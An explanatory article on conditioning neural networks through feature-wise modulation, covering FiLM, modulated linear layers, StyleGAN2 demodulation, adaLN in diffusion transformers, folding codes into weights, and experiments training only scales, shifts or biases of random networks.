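# Feature-wise modulation and modulated linear layers: conditioning one neural network on a code

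## What does it mean to condition a network on a code?

Feature-wise modulation lets one neural network compute many different functions. The network receives its ordinary input, such as an image, and a short vector of numbers called the code vector, or code. The code sets a multiplier, an offset or both for each feature inside the network, while the trained weights stay fixed. Changing the code therefore changes how the network processes the same image. Uses of the technique include image and audio generators and systems that answer questions about pictures.

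### The parts of a network

Most neural networks are stacks of linear layers with simple nonlinear functions in between. A linear layer takes a vector x and returns

y = Wx + b

where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of biases. Each entry of y is a weighted sum of the entries of x, plus a constant. Training adjusts W and b in small steps until the network's outputs fit the examples. The values that pass through the network for one particular input are its activations, and one coordinate of a layer's activations is a feature. A convolutional network slides the same small set of weights across an image, so there a feature is a whole grid of values, a feature map, which records how strongly one pattern is present at each location. Another word for a feature map is a channel.

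A network applies a nonlinear function between its linear layers. This is very often the ReLU, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function, the stacked linear layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer.

Many networks also contain normalization layers, and modulation grew out of these. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced a layer meant to keep activations in a stable range while earlier layers are still changing. The layer takes each feature, subtracts its mean over a small batch of training examples and divides by its standard deviation. This can restrict what the next part of the network can compute, so the layer also has two learned numbers per feature, a scale γ and a shift β, and outputs γ times the normalized value plus β. Training can set γ and β to undo the normalization if that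 works best. In a convolutional network, the layer applies the same normalization, scale and shift at every location of a feature map.

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, kept the learned scale γ and shift β but computed the mean and standard deviation over all the features of one layer for a single example, so the result doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. In both batch and layer normalization, γ and β are fixed after training and are the same for every input. Much of the work on modulation starts by letting a code set them instead.

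### One network for a thousand classes

Suppose we want a generator that turns random noise into a picture from any of a thousand classes, such as puppies, boats or airplanes. *Feature-wise transformations* (2018), an article in the online journal Distill, starts from a similar example. We need a single network with an extra input that specifies the class. Using a separate network for each class would mean training and storing a thousand sets of weights, and it wouldn't use what the classes have in common. Puppies, terriers and dalmatians look alike in many ways, and most of the computation that draws one could also help draw the others. If we also want to specify attributes such as size and color, there are too many combinations to train a network for each.

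That extra input starts as a label, and a learned table can map each label to a vector, called the code. The designer must then choose where to feed the code into the network.

The method that adds the least computation is to join the code to the noise vector, so that the first layer receives one longer vector and only the first weight matrix has to grow. But this assumes that the class matters at the start. If the class mostly affects texture, which the network may determine just before the final pixels, all the layers in between have to pass the class information along unaltered. Joining the code to the input of every layer avoids this assumption and still adds little computation.

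Another option leaves the input alone and adds a bias that depends on the code. It looks like a different method, but for a linear layer it is the same one. Split the weight matrix for the joined input into two blocks, W for the columns that multiply x and U for the columns that multiply the code c. Then the layer's output is

[W U] [x; c] + b = Wx + Uc + b

= Wx + (b + Uc)

and the bracket in the last line is a bias that depends on c alone. If the code is just a list of a thousand numbers, all zero except for a 1 at the position of the class, then Uc is one column of U, and the layer in effect holds a table of a thousand bias vectors. The argument carries over to convolutional layers, apart from effects at the image border. There, as *Feature-wise transformations* points out, joining is the more wasteful form, because the network must learn redundant convolution weights to interpret maps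 that hold one constant value everywhere.

The algebra also shows a limit. Because W is the same for every class, the outputs for any two codes differ by a vector that doesn't depend on x. The difference depends on the input only after the nonlinearity.

Multiplying each feature by a number that depends on the code removes this limit, since the layer's response to x changes with the class. If a feature has the values −1, 0.5 and 3 on three inputs, a ReLU turns them into 0, 0.5 and 3.

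- With a shift of −1 before the ReLU, the results are 0, 0 and 2, so only the strong response survives.
- With a scale of 2, they are 0, 1 and 6.
- With a scale of −1, they are 1, 0 and 0: the feature now responds to the input that the ReLU used to block, and to no other.
- With a scale of 0 the feature is gone.

Gating, a common restricted form of feature-wise modulation, keeps the scale between 0 and 1, so the code can weaken or remove a feature but never amplify or invert it.

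Is it better to add or to multiply? *Feature-wise transformations* gives a reason for each. Products are good at finding matches, because two numbers with the same sign give a positive product and two with opposite signs a negative one. Sums suit problems in which the two sources matter more independently, such as checking whether a feature is present in either of them. The article's own choice is to do both, on the ground that this assumes least about the problem. Scaling and shifting every feature according to a code is feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM. ("Linear" is slightly wrong, as the article admits, since a shift makes the operation affine.)

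The option that needs the most parameters is to generate all the weights from the code. A network that outputs the weights of another network is called a hypernetwork. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, whereas scaling and shifting its outputs takes only 1,024 numbers. If a single linear map produces these values from a code with 128 entries, that map needs about 131,000 weights for the scales and shifts, or about 33.6 million for the full matrix. FiLM is the special case of a hypernetwork that outputs only the scales and shifts, so it has less power to change the computation.

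Older work on multiplicative connections ran into the same problem. Sigaud, Masson and colleagues (2015), in *Gated Networks*, trace such connections back to at least 1981. If every entry of one vector can interact with every entry of another, the layer needs a three-way table of weights, whose size grows with the cube of the layer width. The standard remedy was to project both vectors to a common length and multiply them entry by entry, which is very close to feature-wise scaling.

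### The generator and the modulated network

In a system of this kind, a generator turns the conditioning information (such as a class label, a question or a time step) into scales and shifts, which change the features or weights of the modulated network. In *FiLM*, Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) call these two parts the "FiLM generator" and the "FiLM-ed network".

Their own system answers questions about pictures of simple objects, such as how many cylinders are a certain color. A recurrent network reads the question word by word, and its final state, 4,096 numbers, is the code. A linear map turns the code into a scale and a shift for each of 128 feature maps in each of four blocks of a convolutional network, 1,024 numbers in all. The convolutional network processes the picture, and the question affects that processing only through those 1,024 numbers.

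The modulated network uses the scales and shifts like parameters, but the generator computes them afresh for every question. Training stores the weights that produce them, not the scales and shifts themselves. A generator can also be much simpler. For a fixed list of classes, a table with one row of scales and shifts per class is enough.

The code can come from the modulated network's own input. Perez and colleagues let their layer's scales and shifts depend on either that input or a separate one. Squeeze-and-Excitation networks, the design that won the 2017 ImageNet image-recognition contest, use the network's own input. A small side branch summarizes the current feature maps and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each, and the network multiplies each map by its number. *Feature-wise transformations* calls such models self-conditioned.

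When the code comes from outside the network, an experimenter can hold the image fixed and vary the code, and can supply codes that never occurred in training. If the network instead computes the code from its own input, the experimenter has to change the input or intervene inside the network to change the code. The set of all codes that a network can receive, used or unused, is its code space.

### From style transfer to diffusion transformers

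Modern work on conditioning begins with style transfer, the task of redrawing a photograph in the manner of a given painting. By 2016, networks could do this in one pass, but each could imitate only one painting. Dumoulin, Shlens and Kudlur (2016), in *A Learned Representation For Artistic Style*, suspected that separate networks duplicated work, since many impressionist paintings have similar brush strokes and differ mainly in palette. They trained a single network on 32 varied paintings, sharing all convolution weights but giving each painting its own normalization scales and shifts. To their surprise, these scales and shifts were enough to capture each style. A typical network had about 1.6 million parameters, of which only about 3,000 were specific to each style. To add a painting, they froze the shared weights and trained a new set of scales and shifts. They called the method conditional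 instance normalization ("instance" because the mean and standard deviation are computed from one image at a time).

A table of styles grows with every painting and has no row for a painting that was not in training, a drawback Huang and Belongie raised in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017). In their alternative, the network processes the style image too, and the mean and standard deviation of each resulting feature map become the shift and the scale, so no separate generator is needed. Ghiasi, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the structure of a real-time, arbitrary neural artistic stylization network*, kept a generator but replaced the table with a network that predicts the scales and shifts from the style image. They trained it on roughly 80,000 paintings, and it also worked on paintings it had not seen.

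In the same year, de Vries, Strub and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to question answering about images in *Modulating early visual processing by language*. They let the question influence the image network from its early layers onward, whereas systems usually processed the image and the question separately and combined them near the end. They froze a pretrained image network and used the question to predict small changes to its normalization scales and shifts, which made up less than 1% of its parameters. Because they predicted changes rather than the values themselves, training could start from a network that already worked.

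All of these methods applied the scale and shift directly after a normalization step, as did a short report, *Learning Visual Reasoning Without Strong Priors* (2017). *FiLM*, the longer paper by Perez and colleagues that grew out of that report, tested whether this placement was necessary and found that it was not. FiLM is therefore a general layer, with the earlier methods as special cases.

Image generators then moved the code's effect from the features into the weights. StyleGAN had used adaptive instance normalization, and its images often contained blobs resembling water droplets. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) traced the blobs to normalizing each feature map separately, which can erase information about how strong the maps are relative to one another. Removing the normalization eliminated the droplets, but a code could amplify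 some feature maps tenfold or more, which still had to be controlled. The new design therefore scales the convolution weights according to the code, then rescales them to cancel the expected amplification.

Anokhin, Demochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Image Generators with Conditionally-Independent Pixel Synthesis*, applied this weight modulation to ordinary linear layers, in a generator that computes each pixel separately and uses no spatial convolutions. They called the result a modulated fully-connected layer. Gondal, Rahaman and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Inference with Neural Interpreters*, cite that paper for the layer and rename it the modulated linear layer, or ModLin. ModLin multiplies each input feature of a linear layer by the corresponding entry of a vector computed from the code. Their network uses one shared set of these layers with several learned codes, and each code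 makes the layers act as a different module.

The most widely used form today comes from diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it over many steps. The network's conditioning information includes the time step, which indicates how much noise is left. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) replaced the usual convolutional network with a transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors called tokens. They compared four ways to supply the time step and the class: as two extra tokens, through an additional attention layer, through adaptive layer normalization (adaLN), and through a variant, adaLN-Zero. In adaLN, the scale and shift of each layer normalization are computed from the sum of a time-step vector and a class vector, and are the same for all tokens. AdaLN-Zero adds a set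 of multipliers that start at zero, so each block at first passes its input through unchanged. It produced the best images of the four. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) treats adaLN-Zero as the default and says that starting the multipliers at zero makes training stable.

Most leading text-to-image systems now use diffusion transformers, and adaLN is a common way to supply the time step, according to *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The code often includes a summary of the prompt too. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the prompt summary and time step together determine the modulation in every block, as *Quality-Aware Modulation for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes. The audio generator in *Stable Audio 3* (2026) uses adaLN for the time step and the length of the recording. It computes one set of modulation values for all blocks, and each block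 adds only a few learned offsets, which saves many parameters. *One-Way Coupling via Patchwise Adaptive Normalization in Transformer Surrogates* (2026) applies adaLN in surrogates, which are networks that stand in for a simulation.

The common use of modulation does not prove that a system needs it. When Zeng and colleagues varied one design choice at a time, they found that adaLN brought little benefit for text-to-image generation in their setting. But their baseline already received the full prompt through attention, and adaLN carried only the time step and an averaged version of the text. Their result is evidence about how much those two signals add in such a network. It is much weaker evidence about a network like the one in *FiLM*, where the question affects how the image is processed only through the scales and shifts.

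## How do modulation layers work, and when is scaling activations the same as changing weights?

FiLM rescales the features that pass through a network, and weight modulation rescales its weights. For a fixed code, the two are usually equivalent. For example, multiplying an input feature by 3 and then applying a matrix gives the same result as multiplying the corresponding column of the matrix by 3. The equivalence does not hold in layers that normalize by a statistic of their own input, and it is less useful when the code keeps changing.

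In the formulas, ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and diag(s) is the square matrix with the entries of s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so diag(s)x = s ⊗ x.

### FiLM before a ReLU

For a feature with value F, FiLM is

FiLM(F) = γF + β

and each feature has its own γ and β. In a convolutional network one pair serves a whole feature map, so a larger image doesn't need more of them, as Perez and colleagues point out. FiLM never combines one feature with another. The fixed weights on either side do all the mixing.

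What γ and β achieve depends on the next operation, which is often a ReLU. For a positive scale,

ReLU(γF + β) = γ ReLU(F + β/γ)

so the feature gets through only where F exceeds −β/γ, and γ multiplies whatever gets through. If β is zero, the threshold is zero for every positive γ. A positive scale alone therefore changes how strong a feature is, but never which inputs activate it. That takes a shift or a change of sign.

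A negative scale reverses the condition, so the feature passes through the ReLU where F is below −β/γ. With a scale of zero, the output is ReLU(β) for every input. If β is positive, this constant acts as an extra bias in the next layer, so a zero scale, often described as switching the feature off, does so only when β is zero or negative.

A large scale with a fixed shift moves the threshold towards zero and lets the feature dominate the sums in the next layer. If the shift grows in proportion, the threshold stays in place and the response gets steeper. Subtracting one steep response from another can make a switch. For example, ReLU(100F − 50) − ReLU(100F − 51) is 0 for F below 0.50 and 1 for F above 0.51.

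### Two layers that modulate weights

The modulated linear layer, as Gondal and colleagues define it, is

y = W(x ⊗ LayerNorm(W_c c)) + b

The learned matrix W_c turns the code c into one number per input feature, and LayerNorm normalizes these numbers before they multiply x. W and b are the same for every code, so the layer has a code-dependent scale but no code-dependent shift.

Doubling the code doubles W_c c, but LayerNorm cancels the doubling, so only the code's direction matters (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Without LayerNorm's learned scale and shift, the multipliers average zero, so some must be negative. Every code then flips the sign of some input features, and no code passes x through unchanged.

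Karras and colleagues reach a similar layer from the other side, in the redesigned StyleGAN generator known as StyleGAN2. Guo, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Neural Processes for Learning Implicit Neural Representations*, write it out for a fully connected layer. Let w_ji be the weight from input i to output j, and s_i the scale that the code gives to input i. The layer first computes

w′_ji = s_i w_ji

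and then divides each output's weights by their overall size:

w″_ji = w′_ji / √(Σ_i w′_ji² + ε)

where ε is again a tiny constant. The reason for the division is a piece of statistics. If the inputs are independent and each has standard deviation 1, their variances add, and output j has standard deviation √(Σ_i w′_ji²). Dividing by this number brings it back to 1. Karras and colleagues call the step demodulation.

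Suppose an output has weights 3 and 4. With both scales at 1, the division gives 0.6 and 0.8. With scales of 2 and 0.5, the weights become 6 and 2, and the division gives about 0.95 and 0.32. The code has shifted the balance between the two inputs without making the output larger. Scales of 4 and 1 give the same final weights as 2 and 0.5, because the common factor of 2 cancels here too.

Instance normalization, which this step replaced, measures the standard deviation of each feature map. Karras and colleagues describe the new step as weaker because it relies on an assumption about the inputs instead of measuring them. But it depends only on the weights and the code, so once the code is fixed, the scaling, convolution and normalization together are one ordinary convolution.

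### Adaptive layer normalization and its gate

In a diffusion transformer, each block contains an attention layer, which exchanges information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. A residual connection adds the output of each of these sublayers to its input. With h for a token's vector and G for the sublayer, the modulated version is

h′ = h + α ⊗ G((1 + γ) ⊗ LayerNorm(h) + β)

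where γ, β and α all come from the code. *One-Way Coupling via Patchwise Adaptive Normalization in Transformer Surrogates* writes the scale as 1 + γ, so that a generator output of zero leaves the normalized features alone. The multiplier α is the gate. Nothing confines it to the range from 0 to 1, so it can also amplify or invert what the sublayer adds.

The formula also shows how training begins in adaLN-Zero, where every gate α starts at zero and so h′ = h. While α is zero, changing the sublayer's weights does not affect h′, so these weights get no gradient. Changing α does affect h′, so the gates must become nonzero before the sublayers can begin to learn.

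This generator has many parameters. The largest model of Peebles and Xie has 28 blocks and 1,152 features per token. Each block needs a scale, a shift and a gate for each of its two sublayers, which makes 6 × 1,152 = 6,912 numbers, and the linear layer that outputs them has about 8 million weights. Over 28 blocks, that adds up to 223 million weights, nearly all of the difference between this model's 675 million parameters and the 449 million of a version that receives the code as extra tokens. The generator adds little computation because it runs once per image, not once per token. One pass through the model takes 118.6 billion operations with adaLN-Zero and 119.4 billion with the extra tokens.

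### Folding a fixed code into the weights

Take a linear layer, y = Wx + b, and fix the code. If the modulation scales the inputs by s and shifts them by t,

W(s ⊗ x + t) + b = [W diag(s)] x + (b + Wt)

Column i of the new matrix is column i of W times s_i, and the shift has joined the bias. If the modulation acts on the outputs instead,

γ ⊗ (Wx + b) + β = [diag(γ) W] x + (γ ⊗ b + β)

and the scales multiply the rows. For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let the scales be 10 and 1. Scaling the inputs gives the rows (10, 2) and (30, 4). Scaling the outputs gives (10, 20) and (3, 4).

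This operation, called folding, is exact apart from rounding and leaves the layer with the same number of weights and biases. It also works for convolutions, with feature maps in place of single numbers.

A scale between a ReLU and the next linear layer can be folded into the columns of that layer's weight matrix, and a scale before the ReLU can be folded into the rows of the previous layer's weight matrix. A positive scale can be moved from one side of the ReLU to the other, because ReLU(γF) = γ ReLU(F) when γ is positive. So if all scales are positive and there are no shifts, scaling the outputs of one layer is equivalent to scaling the inputs of the next. A negative scale can't be moved this way, so it matters which side of the ReLU it is on.

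For a fixed question, the whole image network of Perez and colleagues can be folded into an ordinary convolutional network. This includes batch normalization, which after training uses stored averages instead of the current batch's statistics. A 3-by-3 convolution between 128 feature maps has 147,456 weights, but the question determines only 128 multipliers for them, one per output map, and 128 shifts.

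In a block with adaLN, the scale and shift fold into the first matrices of the sublayer. In attention, for instance, one of these is the matrix W_q that computes the "queries" that tokens use to look up one another. With n for the normalized features,

W_q((1 + γ) ⊗ n + β) = [W_q diag(1 + γ)] n + W_q β

The gate folds into the rows and the bias of the sublayer's last matrix.

The normalization itself can't be folded into the weights. Layer normalization computes n = (h − mean of h) / (standard deviation of h). Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map that could be merged into a neighboring matrix, but the division can't be, because the standard deviation is different for every token. LayerNorm gives the same result for h and for 10h, and no linear layer does that unless its output is constant. Folding one code into a diffusion transformer therefore leaves an ordinary transformer with plain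 layer normalization, in which nothing depends on a code.

The LayerNorm inside ModLin acts on W_c c, not on x, so its output is constant once the code is fixed, and the whole layer folds into an ordinary linear layer. The full network of Gondal and colleagues also normalizes the features before they reach these layers, and that normalization remains after folding.

### When the code keeps changing

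Folding a network with a thousand class codes produces a thousand ordinary networks. This makes sense if someone needs only one of them, but storing all thousand would take up the memory that modulation was meant to save.

Training StyleGAN2 runs into a version of this problem. Each image in a batch has its own code and so its own convolution weights, but a standard convolution routine applies one set of weights to the whole batch. Karras and colleagues get around this with grouped convolutions, which divide feature maps into groups with separate weights. They treat the N images in the batch as one image with N groups. One could instead keep the shared weights and scale the features before and after the convolution, which is equivalent by the folding identity.

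In diffusion models the code includes the time step, so the folded weights change at every denoising step. Peebles and Xie generated images in 250 steps, so for a single class their largest model would fold into 250 networks of roughly 450 million weights each, more than 110 billion in total. The scales, shifts and gates for those steps total about 48 million numbers.

The changes between steps are large enough that a network folded at an early, noisy step would be a poor substitute at the last ones. *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines the text-to-image models Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. In each, a few fixed features have enormous values in all image tokens. The most striking in Stable Diffusion 3 is feature 810, where the gate α also has a sharp peak. The size of these activations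 hardly varied across 1,000 prompts, staying near 150, but it rose steadily as the noise was removed. Disrupting them in one layer left the pictures' objects and layout intact but removed fine detail such as hair and eyes. The matching peaks don't prove that the gate alone causes the growth, since a token's vector also accumulates contributions from earlier blocks.

The code can also vary within one input. *One-Way Coupling* deals with physical simulations in which a fixed background, such as the density of a material, affects the flow or wave that the network predicts. The network computes a separate code for each patch of the background, so folding the codes into the weights would give neighboring patches different weights. Because the background doesn't change, the network can compute all the scales, shifts and gates once and reuse them through a 60-step prediction. This takes up to 36%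 fewer operations per step than other conditioning methods with the same number of parameters. Each step then requires only the operations of the same transformer without conditioning, plus the entry-by-entry multiplications and additions.

Modulation vectors can't always be reused across time steps. *Sampling 3D Molecular Conformers with Diffusion Transformers* (Frank, Ripken and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. For each atom, the model adds a time-step vector to a vector that describes the atom's place in the molecule, and a nonlinear network computes six modulation vectors from the sum. The atom's vector stays the same throughout, but because the network is nonlinear, the atom's contribution to the output can't be computed once and added to the time step's. All six vectors have to be recomputed at each step.

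In the extreme case, a network computes the code from the same input it processes. *HyperNetworks* (2016), which gave hypernetworks their name, includes such a design for the LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory. *Real-Time Workload Classification during Driving using HyperNetworks* (2018) gives the formula. A small auxiliary LSTM reads the current input and the main LSTM's state. Two linear maps turn the auxiliary LSTM's own state into a vector d, and the design multiplies row i of the main weight matrix by d_i. This hypernetwork therefore scales rows, and the scales change at every step of the sequence. Folding the scales into the weights is still correct, but if s depends on x, then W diag(s(x)) x is not a linear function of x, and the folded matrix describes the network at only one point.

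### Four logic gates from one set of weights

A small network shows how much a code can change with all weights fixed. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and computes

s = x1 + x2

h1 = ReLU(γ1 s + β1)

h2 = ReLU(γ2 s + β2)

y = h1 − 2 h2

The code is the two scales and two shifts themselves, so there is no generator to train. Since s can only be 0, 1 or 2, we can check every case. Each entry on the right of the table is h1 − 2 h2.

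| Gate | γ1, γ2 | β1, β2 | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (exactly one input is 1) | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | 0 − 2·0 = 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 | 2 − 2·1 = 0 |
| AND (both are 1) | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0 − 2·0 = 0 | 0 − 2·0 = 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 |
| OR (at least one is 1) | 1, 0.5 | 0, −0.5 | 0 − 2·0 = 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 | 2 − 2·0.5 = 1 |
| NAND (not both are 1) | 0, 0.5 | 1, −0.5 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 | 1 − 2·0.5 = 0 |

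With the XOR code, h1 counts the ones, and h2 is zero until the count exceeds 1 and then cancels it. This is the standard solution from the textbook *Deep Learning*, and Ma (2025) recaps the book's chapter on the problem. XOR is a common example because no linear layer can compute it. The two inputs that should give 1 sit at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two corners.

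Halving h2 turns XOR into OR, with h1 unchanged and the threshold of h2 still at s = 1. For AND, the shift of −1 moves the threshold of h1 up to 1, and h2 is off. For NAND, the scale of zero turns h1 into the constant 1, and h2 subtracts from it when both inputs are 1. Folding the NAND code gives an ordinary network whose first layer has the rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) and the biases 1 and −0.5.

A code with a negative scale can produce NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0. The scales −1 and 0 with the shifts 1 and 0 give h1 = ReLU(1 − s) and h2 = 0. The constant functions 0 and 1 are also easy to produce.

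But no code gives XNOR, the opposite of XOR, whose values for s = 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0 and 1. For y to be 1 at both ends, h1 must be at least 1 there, so it is positive throughout and lies on a straight line. Its middle value is then the average of its end values. The middle value of h2 is at most the average of its end values, because a ReLU only bends a line upwards. Since y is h1 minus 2 h2, its middle value is at least the average of its end values, which is 1, so it can't be 0. Modulating y as well would fix this, because a scale of −1 and a shift of 1 turn XOR into XNOR.

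The network also cannot compute functions that treat the two inputs differently, such as copying x1, because its hidden features receive only the sum s, and no later scale or shift can recover which input was 1. It can therefore compute seven of the sixteen possible functions of two binary inputs. Scaling the inputs, as ModLin does, would let the network copy x1, because a scale of zero on x2 leaves s = x1, so which functions it can compute depends on where the designer puts the modulation. Capacity theorems address the same question for networks of realistic size.

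### One family of layers

Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, place these layers in one family. For a code with m entries, the general member is

y = (c_1 T_1 + … + c_m T_m + V) x + (Uc + b)

Each T_i is a learned matrix the same size as the layer's weight matrix, and the code sets how much of each to mix in. Stacked, the matrices form a tensor, a three-way table of weights with one axis each for the code, the input and the output. Apart from its simpler terms, the formula is bilinear, meaning it is linear in x for a fixed code and linear in the code for a fixed x.

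If every T_i is zero, the code affects only the bias, which is the same as concatenating the code with the input. If the T_i are unrestricted, the layer is exactly a hypernetwork whose generator is an affine map. The first bracket is the generated weight matrix, and the second is the generated bias. The formula also covers a nonlinear generator if c is the output of the generator's last hidden layer.

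In the diagonal case, the code generates only the diagonal of a matrix. Without normalization, FiLM on the outputs of a layer W amounts to T_i = diag(g_i) W, where g_i lists how strongly code entry i affects each scale. For ModLin without its LayerNorm, T_i = W diag(g_i). Each matrix in the mixture is therefore W with its rows or columns rescaled, so the matrices take few parameters to store.

For example, a layer might have 512 inputs and 512 outputs, with a code of 64 numbers and a generator that is a single linear map without biases.

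| What the code generates | Numbers per code | Generator weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bias only | 512 | 32,768 |
| Input scales (ModLin, StyleGAN2) | 512 | 32,768 |
| Output scales and shifts (FiLM) | 1,024 | 65,536 |
| Scale, shift and gate (one adaLN-Zero sublayer) | 1,536 | 98,304 |
| Full weight matrix (hypernetwork) | 262,144 | 16,777,216 |

FiLM's generator has a quarter as many weights as the layer, while the full hypernetwork's generator has 64 times as many. According to *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026), early hypernetworks mostly generated full weight tensors for small target networks, and later work broadened the range of generator outputs.

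With a 64-entry code and a linear generator, the hypernetwork and FiLM can each vary the weights in at most 64 independent directions, even though the hypernetwork's generator is much larger. The hypernetwork can learn any 64 directions in the space of 512-by-512 matrices, whereas FiLM's directions can only rescale rows and change biases.

Not every hypernetwork is a conditioning method. In the basic design of *HyperNetworks* (2016), each code describes a layer of the main network, not a task or an input. The codes are learned together with the generator, and the generated weights stay fixed after training, so the result can be stored as a single network. The design was meant to reduce the number of learned parameters.

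### What one diagonal modulation cannot do

Apart from the bias, a layer's output stays in the column space of W, the set of all vectors that W can produce, however its inputs are scaled. This is because W diag(s) x is W applied to the vector s ⊗ x. For example, if W produces only vectors in some plane, the output before the bias is added stays in that plane for every code.

Scaling the outputs can produce vectors outside the column space of W. For example, if the two entries of Wx are always equal, scaling them by 1 and 0 makes them unequal unless both are zero. But output scaling cannot recover information already lost in Wx, as in the gate network, where the first layer had merged x1 and x2. Neither input nor output scaling can raise the rank of W, the number of independent directions in its output.

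Even when W is invertible, diagonal modulation can't produce every weight matrix. If W is the identity, it can stretch, flip or delete features, but it can't swap two of them. More generally, any two rows and two columns of W meet at four entries. If none of these is zero, the product of the two entries on one diagonal divided by the product of the other two stays the same under nonzero scaling of rows and columns, because each scale appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. This ratio is 1·4 / (2·3) = 2/3 for the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), but 5/6 for the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 5), so no such scaling turns one into the other, even when applied to inputs and outputs together.

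These limits hold for one modulated linear layer. If the scaled features lie between two fixed matrices, W_1 and W_2, then even without a ReLU the combined map is

W_2 diag(s) W_1 = s_1 R_1 + … + s_n R_n

where R_i is column i of W_2 times row i of W_1. The scales now mix n fixed matrices, one for each hidden feature. To reach every 512-by-512 matrix in this way, the hidden layer needs at least 262,144 features, and with generic W_1 and W_2 that number is enough. But the generator must also be able to set all the scales independently, and one that reads a code of 64 numbers through a linear map cannot.

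## How many different functions can one set of weights hold?

In one sense, one set of weights can hold infinitely many functions, because a code that multiplies the output by 2, 2.1 or 2.11 gives a different function each time. A more useful measure is how many functions chosen in advance the same weights can produce, each with its own code. For the small gate network, the answer was seven out of sixteen. Larger networks have too many possible functions to check one by one, so the evidence comes from experiments and theorems.

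The weights, the codes, or both must store the information that distinguishes one function from another. Researchers have tried training only the codes while keeping the weights random, and training only the weights while keeping the codes random.

### Random weights with trained scales and shifts

In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) froze the random initial weights of image classifiers and trained only the scale and shift that batch normalization applies to each feature map. They used ResNets, which are convolutional networks with residual connections. The main task was to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes.

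With all 1.7 million parameters trained, a ResNet with 110 layers classified 93.3% of the test images correctly. With only its 8,300 scales and shifts trained, it reached 69.5%, where guessing would give 10%. Larger networks did better:

| Network | Trained scales and shifts | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 layers | 1,120 | 48% |
| 110 layers | 8,300 | 69.5% |
| 14 layers, 32 times as wide | 35,800 | 73% |
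| 866 layers | 64,700 | 82% |

A larger network has more random features to choose from and more scales and shifts to train, so the table can't show which matters more. The method was much weaker on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The best network, with 200 layers, had the right class among its top five predictions for 32% of the images.

To test whether any 8,300 parameters would have done as well, Frankle and colleagues trained two randomly chosen weights per feature map instead of the scale and shift. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17 to 21 percentage points lower. To match the scales and shifts, they had to train 8 random weights per feature map in the shallower networks and 16 in the deeper ones. A likely reason is that a scale has the same effect as multiplying all the weights that produce a feature, whereas a single weight changes only a small part of the feature.

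The scales worked in large part by removing features. In the 110-layer network, 27% of the trained scales were within 0.01 of zero, compared with 4% when every parameter was trained. Setting these scales to exactly zero did not affect accuracy. About another quarter of the scales were negative, compared with about 5% in the fully trained network.

But in an appendix, Frankle and colleagues compare these networks with small ResNets trained in full, each with as many parameters in total as the large network has scales and shifts. The small ResNets were more accurate, by as much as 5 to 10 points. So someone who wants ten unrelated classifiers would do better to store ten small networks than one large random network with ten codes. Sharing weights helps when the weights contain something the functions have in common, as in the style-transfer network of Dumoulin and colleagues.

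### Shifts alone are enough if the layer is wide

Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, removed the scales as well. In their networks the weights are random and frozen, and training changes only the biases of the hidden units, which act as shifts before the activation function. They proved that, for any continuous function on a bounded region, a wide enough random hidden layer with the right biases can approximate the function as closely as desired, with a chance of failure as small as desired. The activation function must output exactly zero below some threshold, as the ReLU does.

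The proof has three steps.

1. By the classical universal approximation theorem, some ordinary network with one hidden layer comes close to the desired function. Its weights can be kept within a fixed range, because several ReLU units with small weights can replace one unit with large weights.
2. In a wide enough random layer, some of the units will by chance have nearly the same weights and biases as the units of that ordinary network.
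3. Every other unit gets a bias so negative that it never activates. Only the matching units are left.

Choosing the biases therefore selects a small network from a large random one. The same random weights can also serve several functions, with only the biases changing from one function to the next. If a random layer works for each of ten functions with probability 99.9%, it works for all ten with probability at least 99%.

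Williams and colleagues calculate their bound on the layer's width for a tiny target network with one input, three hidden units and one output. For a match within 0.05 on each parameter, with a 10% risk of failure, the bound is 8.34 trillion random units. They say this overestimates the widths needed in practice by orders of magnitude, and that the theorem should be read only as showing that some finite width is enough.

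The trillions come from the proof's requirement that a single group of three random units match all nine of the target's parameters. In this example, each random parameter has a 1 in 22 chance of being close enough, so all nine match in about one in 22⁹, or 1.2 trillion, groups. If we search for the three units separately and set their biases by hand, only two weights per unit have to match, and about 5,000 random units are enough. This shortcut doesn't help with images, because a unit that takes a 28 by 28 pixel image as input has 784 input weights, and no layer of realistic size will contain a unit that matches a target in all of them.

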